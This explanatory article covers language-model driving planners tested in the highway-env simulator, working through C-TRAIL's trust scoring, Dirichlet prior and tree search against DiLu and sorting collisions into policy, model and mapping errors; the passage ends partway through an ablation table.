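# Why language-model driving planners crash in simulation: policy, model and mapping errors

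## How does a language model drive a simulated car?

A language-model planner is a driving program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, either chooses a car's next action or supplies information that other software uses to choose it. Researchers began building such planners around 2023 and test them mainly in simulators, where a crash does no real damage. Language models appeal to researchers as a source of common sense because their training text covers a great deal about traffic, including rare situations (such as a truck about to lose its cargo) that may be missing from the data used to train a program only on driving.

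Some of the resulting plans still end in collisions. In *C-TRAIL*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted their own planner's failures into policy, model and mapping errors. These names refer to different steps between a traffic scene and a steering action, so this section explains those steps first.

### Planning without perception

Engineers usually split the software of a self-driving car into three jobs. Perception turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of what is around the car. Planning decides what the car should do next. Control works the steering, throttle and brakes to carry out that decision. The car that the planner directs is called the ego vehicle.

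The simulator experiments test planning alone. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) took each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration directly from the simulator's memory, so no camera had to detect anything. If a planner of this kind crashes, perception errors cannot be the cause. Any information it lacked about the traffic was either lost after the simulator supplied exact numbers or never supplied. Other drivers' intentions were never supplied, since *DiLu* passed on no information about what a vehicle was about to do. Cui and colleagues also ran their planner on two drone-recorded datasets of German traffic, which do contain measurement noise and partly hidden vehicles.

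### The simulator

Most of this work uses highway-env, a simplified, open-source traffic simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. A planner in highway-env normally picks one of five high-level commands, called meta-actions, instead of steering the car directly. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* page lists them, numbered from 0 to 4, as LANE_LEFT, IDLE, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER and SLOWER.

The commands can only change the car's target lane or target speed. The two lane commands shift the target lane by one. FASTER and SLOWER move the target speed up or down a short list of values, which by default are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second (72, 90 and 108 km/h), as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* shows. IDLE leaves both targets unchanged, so a car that receives it at 30 m/s continues at 30 m/s rather than stopping.

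Two small controllers then chase the targets, in the default highway settings 15 times for every decision. The speed controller is one line of arithmetic, given in the Farama Foundation's *Control* page:

$$a = K(v_{\text{target}} - v)$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $v$ the current speed, and $K$ a constant equal to 1/0.6 per second. A car at 24 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore brakes at about 6.7 m/s² at first, and more gently as it slows. The steering controller converts the car's distance from the centre of the target lane into a sideways speed, that speed into a heading, and that heading into an angle of the front wheels.

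The other cars on the road have no language model. Their speed comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule from traffic research. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* sets out its structure: a car's own speed, the gap to the car in front and the speed difference between them go in, and an acceleration comes out. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives highway-env's version, in which the gap a car tries to keep is

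$$d^* = d_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $d_0$ is a minimum distance (10 metres by default), $T$ a time gap (1.5 seconds), $\Delta v$ the closing speed, and $a$ and $b$ the comfortable rates of speeding up and braking. At 24 m/s behind a car going equally fast, the last term vanishes and the desired gap is 10 + 1.5 × 24 = 46 metres. A companion rule called MOBIL governs lane changes. A car moves over only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a fixed limit, and if the change gains enough acceleration for the car itself, with some weight for the neighbours.

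This generally keeps traffic orderly, but before version 1.12 the rules searched for neighbours only on a car's own segment of road, according to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* page. They missed any vehicle just across a segment boundary, even one directly ahead. The original "v0" versions of the merge, roundabout and intersection scenarios keep the old behaviour so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. In those versions, a surrounding car can hit the ego vehicle even when the planner has done nothing wrong.

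### Four kinds of difficulty

Cui and colleagues used four of the simulator's scenarios, the simplest of which is the highway. Its default version, described on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and a reward for driving fast without hitting anything. The difficulty is speed rather than road geometry. The planner makes one decision per second, so at 30 m/s the ego vehicle travels 30 metres before the planner can revise a command that was slightly too risky.

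In the merge scenario, the ego vehicle is already on the main road and has to make room for a car joining from a ramp. The summary table on the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page reverses these roles. The Foundation's code starts the ego vehicle at 30 m/s in the lane next to the ramp and the ramp car at 20 m/s, with an obstacle where the ramp ends. The reward falls if the merging car has to drive below its target speed. A planner that attends only to the lane in front of it will do badly, because the car it must make room for is still in another lane.

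A roundabout adds uncertainty about where the other cars are going. The ego vehicle follows its route automatically, while the planner controls its speed and lane changes. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*, the ego vehicle approaches a two-lane ring at 8 m/s, while the other cars travel at around 16 m/s, each heading for one of three exits chosen at random. The planner cannot tell from a car's position and speed whether it will leave at the next exit or continue round into the ego vehicle's path.

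The intersection has no traffic lights. By default, the planner controls only the ego vehicle's speed, with targets of 0, 4.5 and 9 m/s, and steering is automatic. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* has the ego vehicle turn left from the minor road, the movement with the lowest priority at the junction. Success therefore depends almost entirely on timing, because the planner has to find a gap in crossing traffic and cannot steer to avoid a collision if it misjudges one.

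### One decision from start to finish

Cui and colleagues give a sample prompt for a single decision on a four-lane highway. The ego vehicle, number 659, is at coordinates (408.13, 0.00), travelling at 24.03 m/s. Vehicle 712 is in the same lane, 34 metres ahead and 1.2 m/s slower. Vehicle 992 is one lane to the right, less than 15 metres ahead and almost 7 m/s slower.

A short program writes these numbers into fixed English sentences, adds an intention (drive safely and avoid collisions) and a list of permitted actions, and sends the whole text to the language model. The model replies in text. The sample reply gives the action Turn-Left and labels 992 as ahead and to the right, and 712 as ahead.

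The simulator cannot execute a sentence, so another program, the parser, must extract the action from the model's reply. For highway-env, the parser must convert Turn-Left into LANE_LEFT or its integer code, 0. DiLu instead prompts the model to reason step by step and then finish with just an integer, such as 4 for slowing down.

Now the controller takes over. Suppose there is a free lane on the left. The target lane moves over by one, and the car is suddenly 4 metres from the line it is meant to follow. The steering controller computes a sideways speed of 4/0.6, or about 6.7 m/s, which at the car's present speed means a heading about 16 degrees to the left, and it sets the front wheels to bring the car round. It repeats the calculation at every simulation step, and the angle shrinks as the car nears its new lane. (The sample may not in fact allow this. In the simulator's merge code the lane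 at a sideways coordinate of 0 is the leftmost one, and if the same holds here, highway-env would treat the command as IDLE.)

One simulated second later, the cycle starts again from the cars' new positions. The simulator pauses until the planner answers. Wen and colleagues report that DiLu took 5 to 10 seconds to reach a decision, far too slow for a car that needs one every second. A good result in highway-env is therefore evidence about the quality of a planner's decisions, but not about whether it could make them in time on a road.

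### Letting the model choose

Planners differ in how much they rely on the model's reply. The reply can be the action itself. It can also be advice to a search program that tries out sequences of actions before choosing one, as in C-TRAIL. Or other software can first predict the outcome of each action, and the model then chooses among those outcomes.

DiLu is the best-known early example of direct choice. Wen and colleagues built it from OpenAI models that have since been superseded, and gave it a memory, a reasoning module and a reflection module. The memory stores past scenes, each paired with reasoning that handled the scene correctly, and starts with a few examples written by hand. At every decision, the reasoning module converts a text description of the current scene into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning), retrieves the most similar stored scenes, and adds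 them to the prompt as worked examples. GPT-3.5 then writes out its reasoning and picks a meta-action.

Reflection happens after the drive. If the run ends safely, the system stores several decisions from the run in memory unchanged. After a collision, it gives the scene and the faulty reasoning to the stronger GPT-4, asks it to identify the mistake and correct the reasoning, and stores the corrected version in memory.

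A run succeeded if the ego vehicle avoided collisions for 30 decisions, made one per second. Without examples in the prompt, the model never succeeded, and the median run lasted fewer than five decisions. With 40 memories and five examples per prompt, almost every run succeeded. Both conditions used the same language model and simulator, so the difference came from the prompt's contents.

Wen and colleagues also compared DiLu with GRAD, a planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). On a four-lane road, DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs, and GRAD, after 600,000 training episodes, succeeded in 69%. With ten test scenarios per setting, that difference is too small to rank them. In denser traffic on five lanes, which neither planner had been tuned for, DiLu's success rate fell to 35%, while GRAD lost 85% of its performance.

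The DiLu paper claims that the causes of dangerous situations are easy to find because the model writes out its reasoning. This seems too optimistic, since the written reasoning covers only one step in the process. If the scene description leaves out a car or the parser picks up the wrong number, the car can crash even if the reasoning is flawless.

### Letting the model advise a search

A search planner looks ahead before it acts. With five possible actions at each of ten decisions, it faces 5¹⁰ sequences, close to ten million, and no planner that queries a simulator can try them all. C-TRAIL uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a limited number of trials and concentrates them on the sequences that look most promising.

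Each trial has four steps. The program chooses a path through the tree of actions it has already explored (selection). When it reaches a situation not yet in the tree, it adds that situation (expansion). From there it takes random actions until the car crashes or the trial reaches a cutoff (rollout). It then passes the resulting score back up the path, updating the average for each action (backpropagation).

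The language model comes in at selection, through the prior: a set of probabilities over actions that steers the search before it has results of its own. In a common form of the rule, the program picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the action's average score so far, $P$ its prior, $n$ the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ the number of trials through that fork, and $c$ a constant that sets the weight of the prior. Here is an invented example after nine trials, with $c = 1$ and only three actions for simplicity:

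| Action | Prior $P$ | Visits $n$ | Average score $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | 0.6 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| SLOWER | 0.3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.925 |
| LANE_LEFT | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The language model ranked FASTER highest, so the search tried it most, but those trials scored poorly. SLOWER now has the highest total and gets the tenth trial. If that trial scores 0.30, SLOWER's average drops to 0.60 and its visits rise to four, but it still leads.

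When the trials run out, the program executes the action with the most visits, which is usually steadier than choosing the one with the highest average. But if the search had stopped after nine trials, the car would have accelerated, because FASTER had the most visits, five, despite having the worst average in the table. Given enough trials, the search can overcome bad advice. Cui and colleagues allowed 50 trials per decision.

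### Where the errors enter

If the ego vehicle in the sample scene hits vehicle 712, the slower car in its own lane, the crash looks the same whichever step in the chain failed.

The failure may be a **model error**, meaning that the planner's picture of the traffic, or of how it will develop, is wrong or incomplete, so a dangerous action looks safe. Perhaps 712 was missing from the information the planner used, or the planner wrongly expected it to speed up. "Model" here means the planner's model of the road, not the language model, which may have reasoned well from a bad description.

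The planner's picture of the traffic may instead have included 712, in the correct lane and at the correct distance, and the planner still chose FASTER. This is a **policy error**, in which the planner chooses a dangerous action although its picture of the traffic was good enough to choose a safe one. In a direct design like DiLu's, the error arises in the model's reply, while in a search it can arise in the prior, the scores or the final count of visits.

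The planner may instead have chosen a lane change that would have avoided vehicle 712, but the simulator received IDLE. This is a **mapping error**, also called a grounding error, in which the planner intends the right action but the simulator executes a different one. It occurs after the planner has chosen, when the parser and the simulator turn a word into a command.

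## How does C-TRAIL turn a language model's answers into an action?

C-TRAIL prompts a language model for the positions of the surrounding cars and a recommended action for the ego vehicle, scores how believable the answers are, and then uses a tree search to choose the action. Cui and colleagues divide this process into three stages that repeat at every decision. Recall prompts the model and scores its answers, Plan runs the tree search, and Update adjusts the scores after the car has moved.

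DiLu and one of the planners in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) pass the language model's chosen action straight to the simulator, so a single bad reply can cause a crash. C-TRAIL adds several steps between the reply and the action, so other evidence can outweigh a bad reply. Each of these steps can also fail, and the three error classes describe failures at different steps.

### Five answers to one question

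The prompt is the text from the sample scene above, and the reply has a fixed form. One line gives the recommended action, and another lists relations as triples, such as (659, 992, RightAhead), meaning that vehicle 992 is ahead of vehicle 659 and to its right. Cui and colleagues list (992, 659, RightAhead) as an incorrect output because the reversed order puts the ego vehicle in front of the car it is following. A reply is also incorrect if it uses a label outside the vocabulary, such as TopLeft, or names two actions.

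C-TRAIL sends this prompt to the language model five times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. At 0.7 the five replies can differ, and C-TRAIL treats the amount of disagreement among them as a sign of the model's uncertainty. Repeating the prompt would be pointless at a temperature of zero, because the replies would be nearly identical. C-TRAIL makes all five calls before the search begins and does not call the language model during the search.

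Suppose four of the five replies label vehicle 992 as RightAhead and one labels it Ahead. Three replies recommend Faster and two recommend Slower. These votes are invented, but the constants used below to turn them into probabilities come from C-TRAIL, except where marked as assumed.

### Scoring the answers

For each vehicle, C-TRAIL computes an agreement score from the five relation labels:

$$c_{\text{llm}} = p_{\max} - 0.3\,H, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

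Here $p_k$ is the share of replies that gave label $k$, $p_{\max}$ is the largest of these shares, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how scattered the replies are and is zero when they all agree. For vehicle 992, the largest share is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.50, so the score is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.65.

| Relation votes | Largest share | Entropy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
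| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | −0.28 |

One reply that differs from the others lowers the score by more than a third, and five different labels would make it negative unless the software sets a minimum of zero.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, though. All five replies come from the same model reading the same prompt, and if something in the prompt's wording misleads the model, it can make the same mistake five times and earn a perfect 1.00. For this reason C-TRAIL also computes a kinematic score, which checks the claimed relation against the measured motion of the vehicles. The kinematic score is a weighted sum of four parts:

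$$c_{\text{kin}} = \omega_1 s_1 + \omega_2 s_2 + \omega_3 s_3 + \omega_4 s_4, \qquad \omega_1 = \dots = \omega_4 = 0.25$$

The settings for this score include a maximum speed of 40 m/s and a decay constant of 0.5 for acceleration. Equal weights make the check rather forgiving. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a relation that gets 0 on one part and 1 on the rest still scores 0.75 overall.

The filter that Cui and colleagues test multiplies the two scores, so a relation scores high only if it has both agreement and physical plausibility. If the kinematic score for vehicle 992 were 0.9 (an assumed figure), the product would be 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

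The search needs one trust score for the whole decision, and C-TRAIL obtains it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

$$C_t = \sigma(x_t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x_t$ combines the agreement and kinematic scores. C-TRAIL must scale, shift or add up the scores before applying the sigmoid, because their product alone could not give the trust of 0.89 that Cui and colleagues report in ordinary highway driving. The product is never above 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is only 0.73. The paper's table of settings has no values for this step, so the example assumes a combined trust of 0.6.

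The scores also weight the relations themselves. An embedding model from OpenAI turns text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the weighting amounts to

$$\tilde{e}_i = c_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for vehicle $i$'s relation and $c_i$ its trust. A small neural network (a transformer with two layers) then condenses the weighted relations into one summary of the scene, which the paper calls $\mathbf{Z}_t$.

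This weighting makes sense for filtering out false statements, but it is an odd way to handle cars. If the replies disagree about where vehicle 992 is, its relation shrinks to about 59% of its full size, and would shrink further with less agreement, even though the vehicle is still on the road. A careful human driver who was unsure where a car was would leave it more room.

### From votes to a prior

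The recommended actions take a different route from the relations. C-TRAIL counts the votes for each of the five actions, converts them to shares, and adds a smoothing constant of 0.1 so that no action starts at zero. For the example this gives

$$f(\text{Faster}) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, \qquad f(\text{Slower}) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$$

and 0.1 for each of the other three actions. It then multiplies every value by the same factor, which grows with trust:

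$$\alpha(a) = f(a)\,(1 + \beta\, C_t), \qquad \beta = 1.5$$

When trust is 0.6, the factor is 1 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.9, which gives 1.33 for Faster, 0.95 for Slower, and 0.19 for each of the others.

These five numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. An ordinary distribution over actions is like a loaded five-sided die: each roll gives one action. A Dirichlet distribution is more like a bag of such dice, each loaded differently, from which C-TRAIL draws one die per decision. The loading of that die is the prior that steers the search. On average over many draws, an action's probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all five:

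| Action | Votes | $f(a)$ | $\alpha(a)$ | Mean prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 3 | 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Slower | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Lane left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Lane right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Because of the smoothing, three actions that no reply recommended share 20% of the average prior, and even an action that every reply recommended would get only 73%.

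Trust has no effect on these averages. The factor 1.9 multiplies all five parameters, so it cancels when C-TRAIL divides by their sum, and the mean prior for Faster would be 0.47 at any trust score. Under the formula, lower trust makes individual draws more erratic, which matters for policy errors, although Cui and colleagues describe the prior as flattening.

C-TRAIL computes the trust score from the relations but the prior from the recommended actions. The score therefore reflects only whether the language model seems to have located the other cars correctly. A model can locate every car correctly and still recommend accelerating into one of them, and C-TRAIL then gives the bad advice a high trust score.

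### The search

C-TRAIL then runs the tree search described above, with 50 trials per decision and a look-ahead of ten steps, or ten seconds of driving. Its selection rule is the one given there with one change: the trust score multiplies the bonus, which becomes

$$\lambda\, C_t\, P\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Here $\lambda$ replaces the constant $c$, and $P$ is the prior that C-TRAIL drew for this decision. The language model's advice has three times as much weight at a trust of 0.9 as at 0.3.

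The usual rule for tree search has no prior at all. *SYMPHONY* (2026) gives it as

$$\bar{Q}(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to an option and $N(p)$ visits to the fork above it. The bonus here depends only on the counts. An option with no visits has a zero in the denominator and so an infinite bonus, which means that the program tries everything at least once. C-TRAIL divides by one plus the count, so an action with a small prior can go untried for a long time. Take Lane left at its mean prior of 0.07, with trust at 0.6. If the program has not tried it in 49 trials, its bonus is still only 0.6 × 0.067 × 7, or about 0.28. If the average score of another action is well above that, Lane left may never get a trial, even if it is the only safe way out.

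Cui and colleagues write that when trust is low, the search relies more on "Q-values and exploration". In the formula, however, low trust shrinks the whole exploration bonus, so the search relies more on the Q-values, which are average scores, and explores less. With zero trust, it would keep returning to whichever action did best in its first few trials. C-TRAIL has a separate fallback for deployment. If trust falls below a threshold $\eta$, or the language model takes too long, the planner discards the advice and runs a search dominated by exploration. The table of settings has no value for $\eta$.

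The search also uses the same prior at every decision point. That prior comes from five replies about what to do in the present scene, but it still affects the simulated choices two, five and nine seconds later. If the replies favour Faster, the prior biases the search towards accelerating again at each later step, even when the gap ahead has already closed.

Fifty trials are enough to cover the first two decisions reasonably well, but not much more. With five possible actions at each decision, there are 25 sequences of two actions and 125 of three, and each trial adds at most one new situation to the tree. Beyond the second decision, the program scores an action mostly by what happens when the car drives on at random.

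The printed procedure ends a trial once the discount factor, 0.99 per step, has shrunk a future reward to below 1% of its value. That would take 459 steps, more than seven minutes of driving, so the separate depth limit of ten in the settings must end the trial first. The procedure also never increases $N$, the number of trials through a fork, which would keep the bonus at zero throughout. Presumably this is a slip in the write-up and the software counts visits properly.

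Once C-TRAIL has chosen an action, it throws the tree away and builds a new one at the next decision.

### After the car has moved

The simulator now returns the vehicles' new positions and a reward for the step, and C-TRAIL uses both to revise its trust. If a vehicle is still in view, the program recomputes its scores. If not, it carries the old ones forward. It then pulls the agreement score towards a neutral value of 0.5:

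$$c^{\text{new}} = \gamma_t\, c + (1-\gamma_t)\times 0.5, \qquad \gamma_t = 0.95 + 0.05\,\sigma(\kappa_r r_t)$$

Here $c$ is the recomputed or carried-over score, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\kappa_r$ is a constant that sets how sensitive the rule is to reward. The rule is meant to reduce confidence in old answers after a bad step.

This correction is very small, since $\gamma_t$ stays between 0.95 and 1 whatever the reward. If vehicle 992 disappears from view with an agreement score of 0.65 and the step goes as badly as possible, its score falls to 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.643. After ten such steps, an entire run in these experiments, it would still be 0.59. The correction moves scores toward 0.5, so a score of 0.30 would rise slightly after an equally bad step. Because the correction is so small, most of any real change in trust must come from recomputing the scores for vehicles that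 the planner can still see.

Kinematic scores are not pulled in this way. Cui and colleagues say the program always recomputes them from measurements, but their formula keeps a vehicle's last score for as long as the vehicle is out of view, such as when a truck hides it.

C-TRAIL also smooths the parameters of the prior from one decision to the next:

$$\alpha_{t+1}(a) = 0.7\,\alpha_t(a) + 0.3\,\tilde{\alpha}_{t+1}(a)$$

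where $\tilde{\alpha}_{t+1}(a)$ is the value that the vote formula gives with the updated trust. This keeps the planner from changing its mind completely every second, but it also slows its response to a sudden danger. Suppose that at the next decision the car ahead brakes and all five replies recommend Slower, with trust still at 0.6. The fresh parameters would be 2.09 for Slower and 0.19 for Faster. If C-TRAIL blends them with the old ones, it gets 1.29 and 0.99. The mean prior is then 0.45 for Slower and 0.35 for Faster, although nobody voted for Faster this time.

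It is unclear whether this happens in practice. In the paper's text, each new search starts from the smoothed parameters, but the printed procedure computes the parameters from the vote formula alone, without using the previous step. The two versions would behave quite differently in the second after a car brakes.

Before any of this, Cui and colleagues train the network that condenses the relations. They leave the language model as it is. Training uses 100,000 decisions per scenario and has two goals. One is to lower trust where the search's scores turned out to be wrong, by minimising

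$$C_t\,(Q - R)^2$$

where $Q$ is the search's score for an action and $R$ the total reward that actually followed. This term alone would drive trust to zero, since zero trust makes it vanish. The other goal works against that. It rewards the prior for favouring actions that did better than average, in proportion to trust, and penalises it for departing from the scores that the search found.

In the formula for the prior, every term except trust is a vote count or a fixed constant, and trust cancels out of the mean. Taken literally, the formula means that this training can change how much the draws vary, but cannot make the prior favor braking on average when the language model keeps recommending acceleration.

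### Results against DiLu

Cui and colleagues compared C-TRAIL with seven other planners, the strongest of which was DiLu, the direct planner from Wen and colleagues. Each run lasted ten decisions, one per second, and the figures are averages over five random seeds. The success criterion here involves a threshold of 2 metres, whereas DiLu's own paper required 30 decisions without a collision.

| Scenario | DiLu | C-TRAIL with GPT-3.5 | C-TRAIL with GPT-4o |
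|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73.2% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Merge | about 71% | 85.1% | 87.1% |
| Roundabout | 68.2% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| Intersection | 64.0% | 82.3% | 84.2% |

With GPT-4o, C-TRAIL's average gain over DiLu is 17.0 percentage points, and the largest gain is 20.2 points, at the intersection. C-TRAIL's planned paths were also more accurate. On the highway, its average error at the end of the path was 0.80, compared with 2.81 for DiLu.

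Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, a considerably stronger model, raised C-TRAIL's average success rate by only 1.3 points and slightly lowered it at the roundabout. This suggests that the scoring and the search contribute more than the quality of the individual replies. The small difference also makes it less of a concern that the description of the baselines omits which language model DiLu used. Even with GPT-3.5, C-TRAIL's success rate is more than 13 points higher than DiLu's in every scenario.

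Cui and colleagues then increased traffic density by 50% and used up to five lanes on the highway and merge roads. C-TRAIL's success rate fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points across the four simulated scenarios and the two sets of recorded German traffic, compared with 8.4 points for DiLu. C-TRAIL succeeded in 85.7% of highway runs and 83.0% of roundabout runs on the unmodified recorded traffic.

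These figures can only be used to compare planners within the same paper. GRAD, the planner trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 69% of four-lane highway runs in DiLu's paper and in 31.2% of highway runs in C-TRAIL's. The two papers differ in run length, success criterion and possibly training, any of which could explain the gap. C-TRAIL's success rate of 88.3% also does not mean that it crashed in the other 11.7% of runs.

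### What does the search look ahead with?

To try out an action, the search has to predict what would happen next. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) states that this usually requires a model of the environment that the program can run forward and reset. Purely text-based tasks can do without one, because a program can return to an earlier situation by replaying the conversation up to that point. This isn't enough in traffic, where the program has to predict where every car will be a second later.

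For this step, C-TRAIL's printed procedure uses a function $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state and a reward. The procedure does not define this function, and the two obvious candidate definitions lead to very different explanations of why the car crashes.

The function could be a copy of highway-env in which the program tries an action, sees what happens and starts again. Every vehicle would have the same position and follow the same rules as in the real run. The procedure fits this reading fairly well, because it passes the current state into the search. The procedure also takes the summary of the relations, $\mathbf{Z}_t$, as an input, but none of its later formulas use it. On this reading, the relations affect the choice of action only through the trust score.

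Alternatively, the search may work from the filtered picture, which contains only the cars whose relations were trusted enough. This fits Cui and colleagues' explanation of one of their crashes, in which C-TRAIL filtered out an approaching vehicle, number 840, and the planner took the lane to be clear. If the search had used a copy of the simulator, filtering could hardly have had that effect, because vehicle 840 would have been in the copy and trials that moved into its path would have ended in collisions.

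A filtered set of relations is not enough to run a simulation. A relation such as RightAhead gives no distance or speed, so the program could not calculate when two cars would meet. It would need the measured positions and speeds, perhaps only for the vehicles that passed the filter. That design would be workable, but the procedure does not describe it.

The recorded German traffic makes the question harder. The recorded vehicles cannot react to a car that was not there, so the program must either predict how they would move or replay what they did next. A replay would let the search use information about the future that would not be available to a real car.

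Cui and colleagues tested plain tree search, without a language model, and it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs in the denser highway traffic. This is weak evidence that the search doesn't use a perfect copy of the simulator. A search that used the true outcome of each action should do better, even with few trials, but a planner might avoid every collision and still fail a run by missing the 2-metre threshold.

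Cui and colleagues have released their source code, and the definition of $\mathcal{T}$ there should show whether the search runs on a copy of the simulator or on the filtered picture. This affects how to read the error classes. If the search runs on a copy of the simulator, it includes all the traffic, so a crash in which C-TRAIL chose a dangerous action looks like a policy error even if the language model had failed to keep track of a car. If it runs on the filtered picture, the same crash can be a model error.

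## When is a collision a policy error?

Cui and colleagues attribute nearly half of C-TRAIL's failures to policy errors. They define a policy error as a case in which the prior gives similar probabilities to conflicting actions, such as speeding up and slowing down, which makes the search's average scores oscillate. Their example is a highway run in which the planner accelerates with vehicle 24 directly ahead. Their definition is narrower than one that covers any dangerous choice made with an adequate picture of the traffic.

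That definition covers only one cause of bad choices. If all five replies had recommended accelerating towards vehicle 24, the prior would have been lopsided instead of balanced, but the decision would have been just as bad. A planner like DiLu does no search, so it has no scores that could oscillate, but it can still choose badly. The broader definition covers both cases.

The example is hard to check because Cui and colleagues do not report the gap between the cars, the five votes or the number of trials that each action received. Accelerating behind another car is normal with a gap of 80 metres and reckless with a gap of 10. C-TRAIL's trust score might not have flagged the action. Its kinematic part compares the speed, acceleration, heading and lane that the recommended action should produce with the observed ones. This tests only whether the action is physically feasible, so an action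 that leads to a collision could still pass.

A planner that wavers between actions hasn't necessarily made a policy error. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.5-9B switched from creeping forward to swerving left, went back to creeping, and still crashed. It was wrong about how the blocking vehicle was moving and which side was clear to pass. The crash was a model error because every action followed from these same mistakes.

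### How a close vote becomes a bad action

In the earlier example, where three replies recommend Faster and two recommend Slower, the mean prior is 0.47 for Faster and 0.33 for Slower whatever the trust. But C-TRAIL searches with a single random draw, and the spread of the draws depends on the sum $S$ of the five Dirichlet parameters. An action with mean prior $m$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{S+1}}$$

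Whatever the votes are, this sum lies between 1.5 at zero trust and 3.75 at full trust. These values are very small for a Dirichlet distribution, so the draws vary widely.

They vary so much that Slower, with two votes, often gets a higher prior than Faster, with three. The other three actions drop out of this comparison, and the probability is

$$P\left(B > \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad B \sim \text{Beta}\big(\alpha(\text{Slower}),\, \alpha(\text{Faster})\big)$$

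| Trust | Sum of parameters | Mean prior for Faster | Standard deviation | Draws in which Slower beats Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 38% |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 37% |

So in more than a third of such decisions, the minority recommendation steers the search more strongly than the majority one. Here the minority action is the cautious one, but if the votes were reversed, accelerating would steer the search more strongly in 38% of draws even though most replies had recommended braking.

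Even when all five replies recommend Slower and trust is 0.6, some other action gets the highest prior in roughly one draw in eight.

C-TRAIL also makes a new draw every second. If the votes stay at three to two and trust stays at 0.6, two successive draws rank Faster and Slower differently 47% of the time. The smoothing between decisions does not prevent this, because it applies to the parameters, not the draws. The planner could therefore speed up, brake and speed up again without any change in the traffic or in the language model's advice.

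The oscillation that Cui and colleagues describe happens within a single decision, where the prior stays fixed for all 50 trials. The average score of each action does change, and it is noisy because C-TRAIL scores an action largely by driving at random afterwards. Suppose, using invented rates, that this random driving ends in a crash 50% of the time after Faster and 35% of the time after Slower, and that a balanced prior gives each action 25 trials. Faster would still have the better average about 14% of the time. A prior that strongly favours Slower would make this mistake less likely, because Faster would get few trials and C-TRAIL executes the action with the most visits.

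The published explanation, that the decision depends on noisy scores when two priors are similar, is plausible. The formulas also imply that the priors are noisy, even when the votes are not close.

### Low trust makes the search greedier

Under the formulas, low trust makes individual draws less flat, even though it is supposed to flatten the prior and encourage exploration. At zero trust, all five parameters in the example are below 1, and a draw from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters that small usually puts most of the probability on one action.

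The smaller exploration bonus can also keep an action from being tried at all. Suppose the planner tries Faster first and Faster keeps scoring 0.5. With mean priors and a trust of 0.9, the bonus for the untried Slower exceeds Faster's total after five trials, so the planner tries Slower on the sixth. With a trust of 0.1, Slower's bonus after 49 trials is 0.1 × 0.33 × 7, or 0.23, which is still below Faster's score, so the planner would accelerate without ever having tried Slower.

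This is a bad way to handle unreliable advice, because unreliable advice is a reason to try more actions. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, incorrect relations lowered trust from 0.87 to 0.43. In the three-to-two example, a fall of that size would halve the exploration bonus but barely change the prior. Slower would beat Faster in about 39% of draws instead of 37%.

The size of the effect depends on how C-TRAIL scales its scores. Highway-env's rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, as *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* notes, so a safe ten-step trial could total several points. In the example, Slower's bonus is at most 2.3 even with full trust, so if C-TRAIL used those totals directly, the search might never switch from the first action that avoided a crash. The planner's high success rates suggest that the software rescales the scores somewhere, though the published selection rule doesn't include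 this step.

### What happens without the prior?

Cui and colleagues tested this part of C-TRAIL in two ways. They replaced the Dirichlet prior with a standard search rule that has no prior, and they varied the update rate (normally 0.3), which sets how much of each new prior comes from the latest votes. A third test, which removed the smoothing of the trust score over time, is also relevant. The figures are success rates under C-TRAIL's 2-metre criterion.

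| Scenario | Full C-TRAIL | No Dirichlet prior | Update rate 0.9 | No smoothing of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 88.3% | 63.5% | 78.2% | 82.3% |
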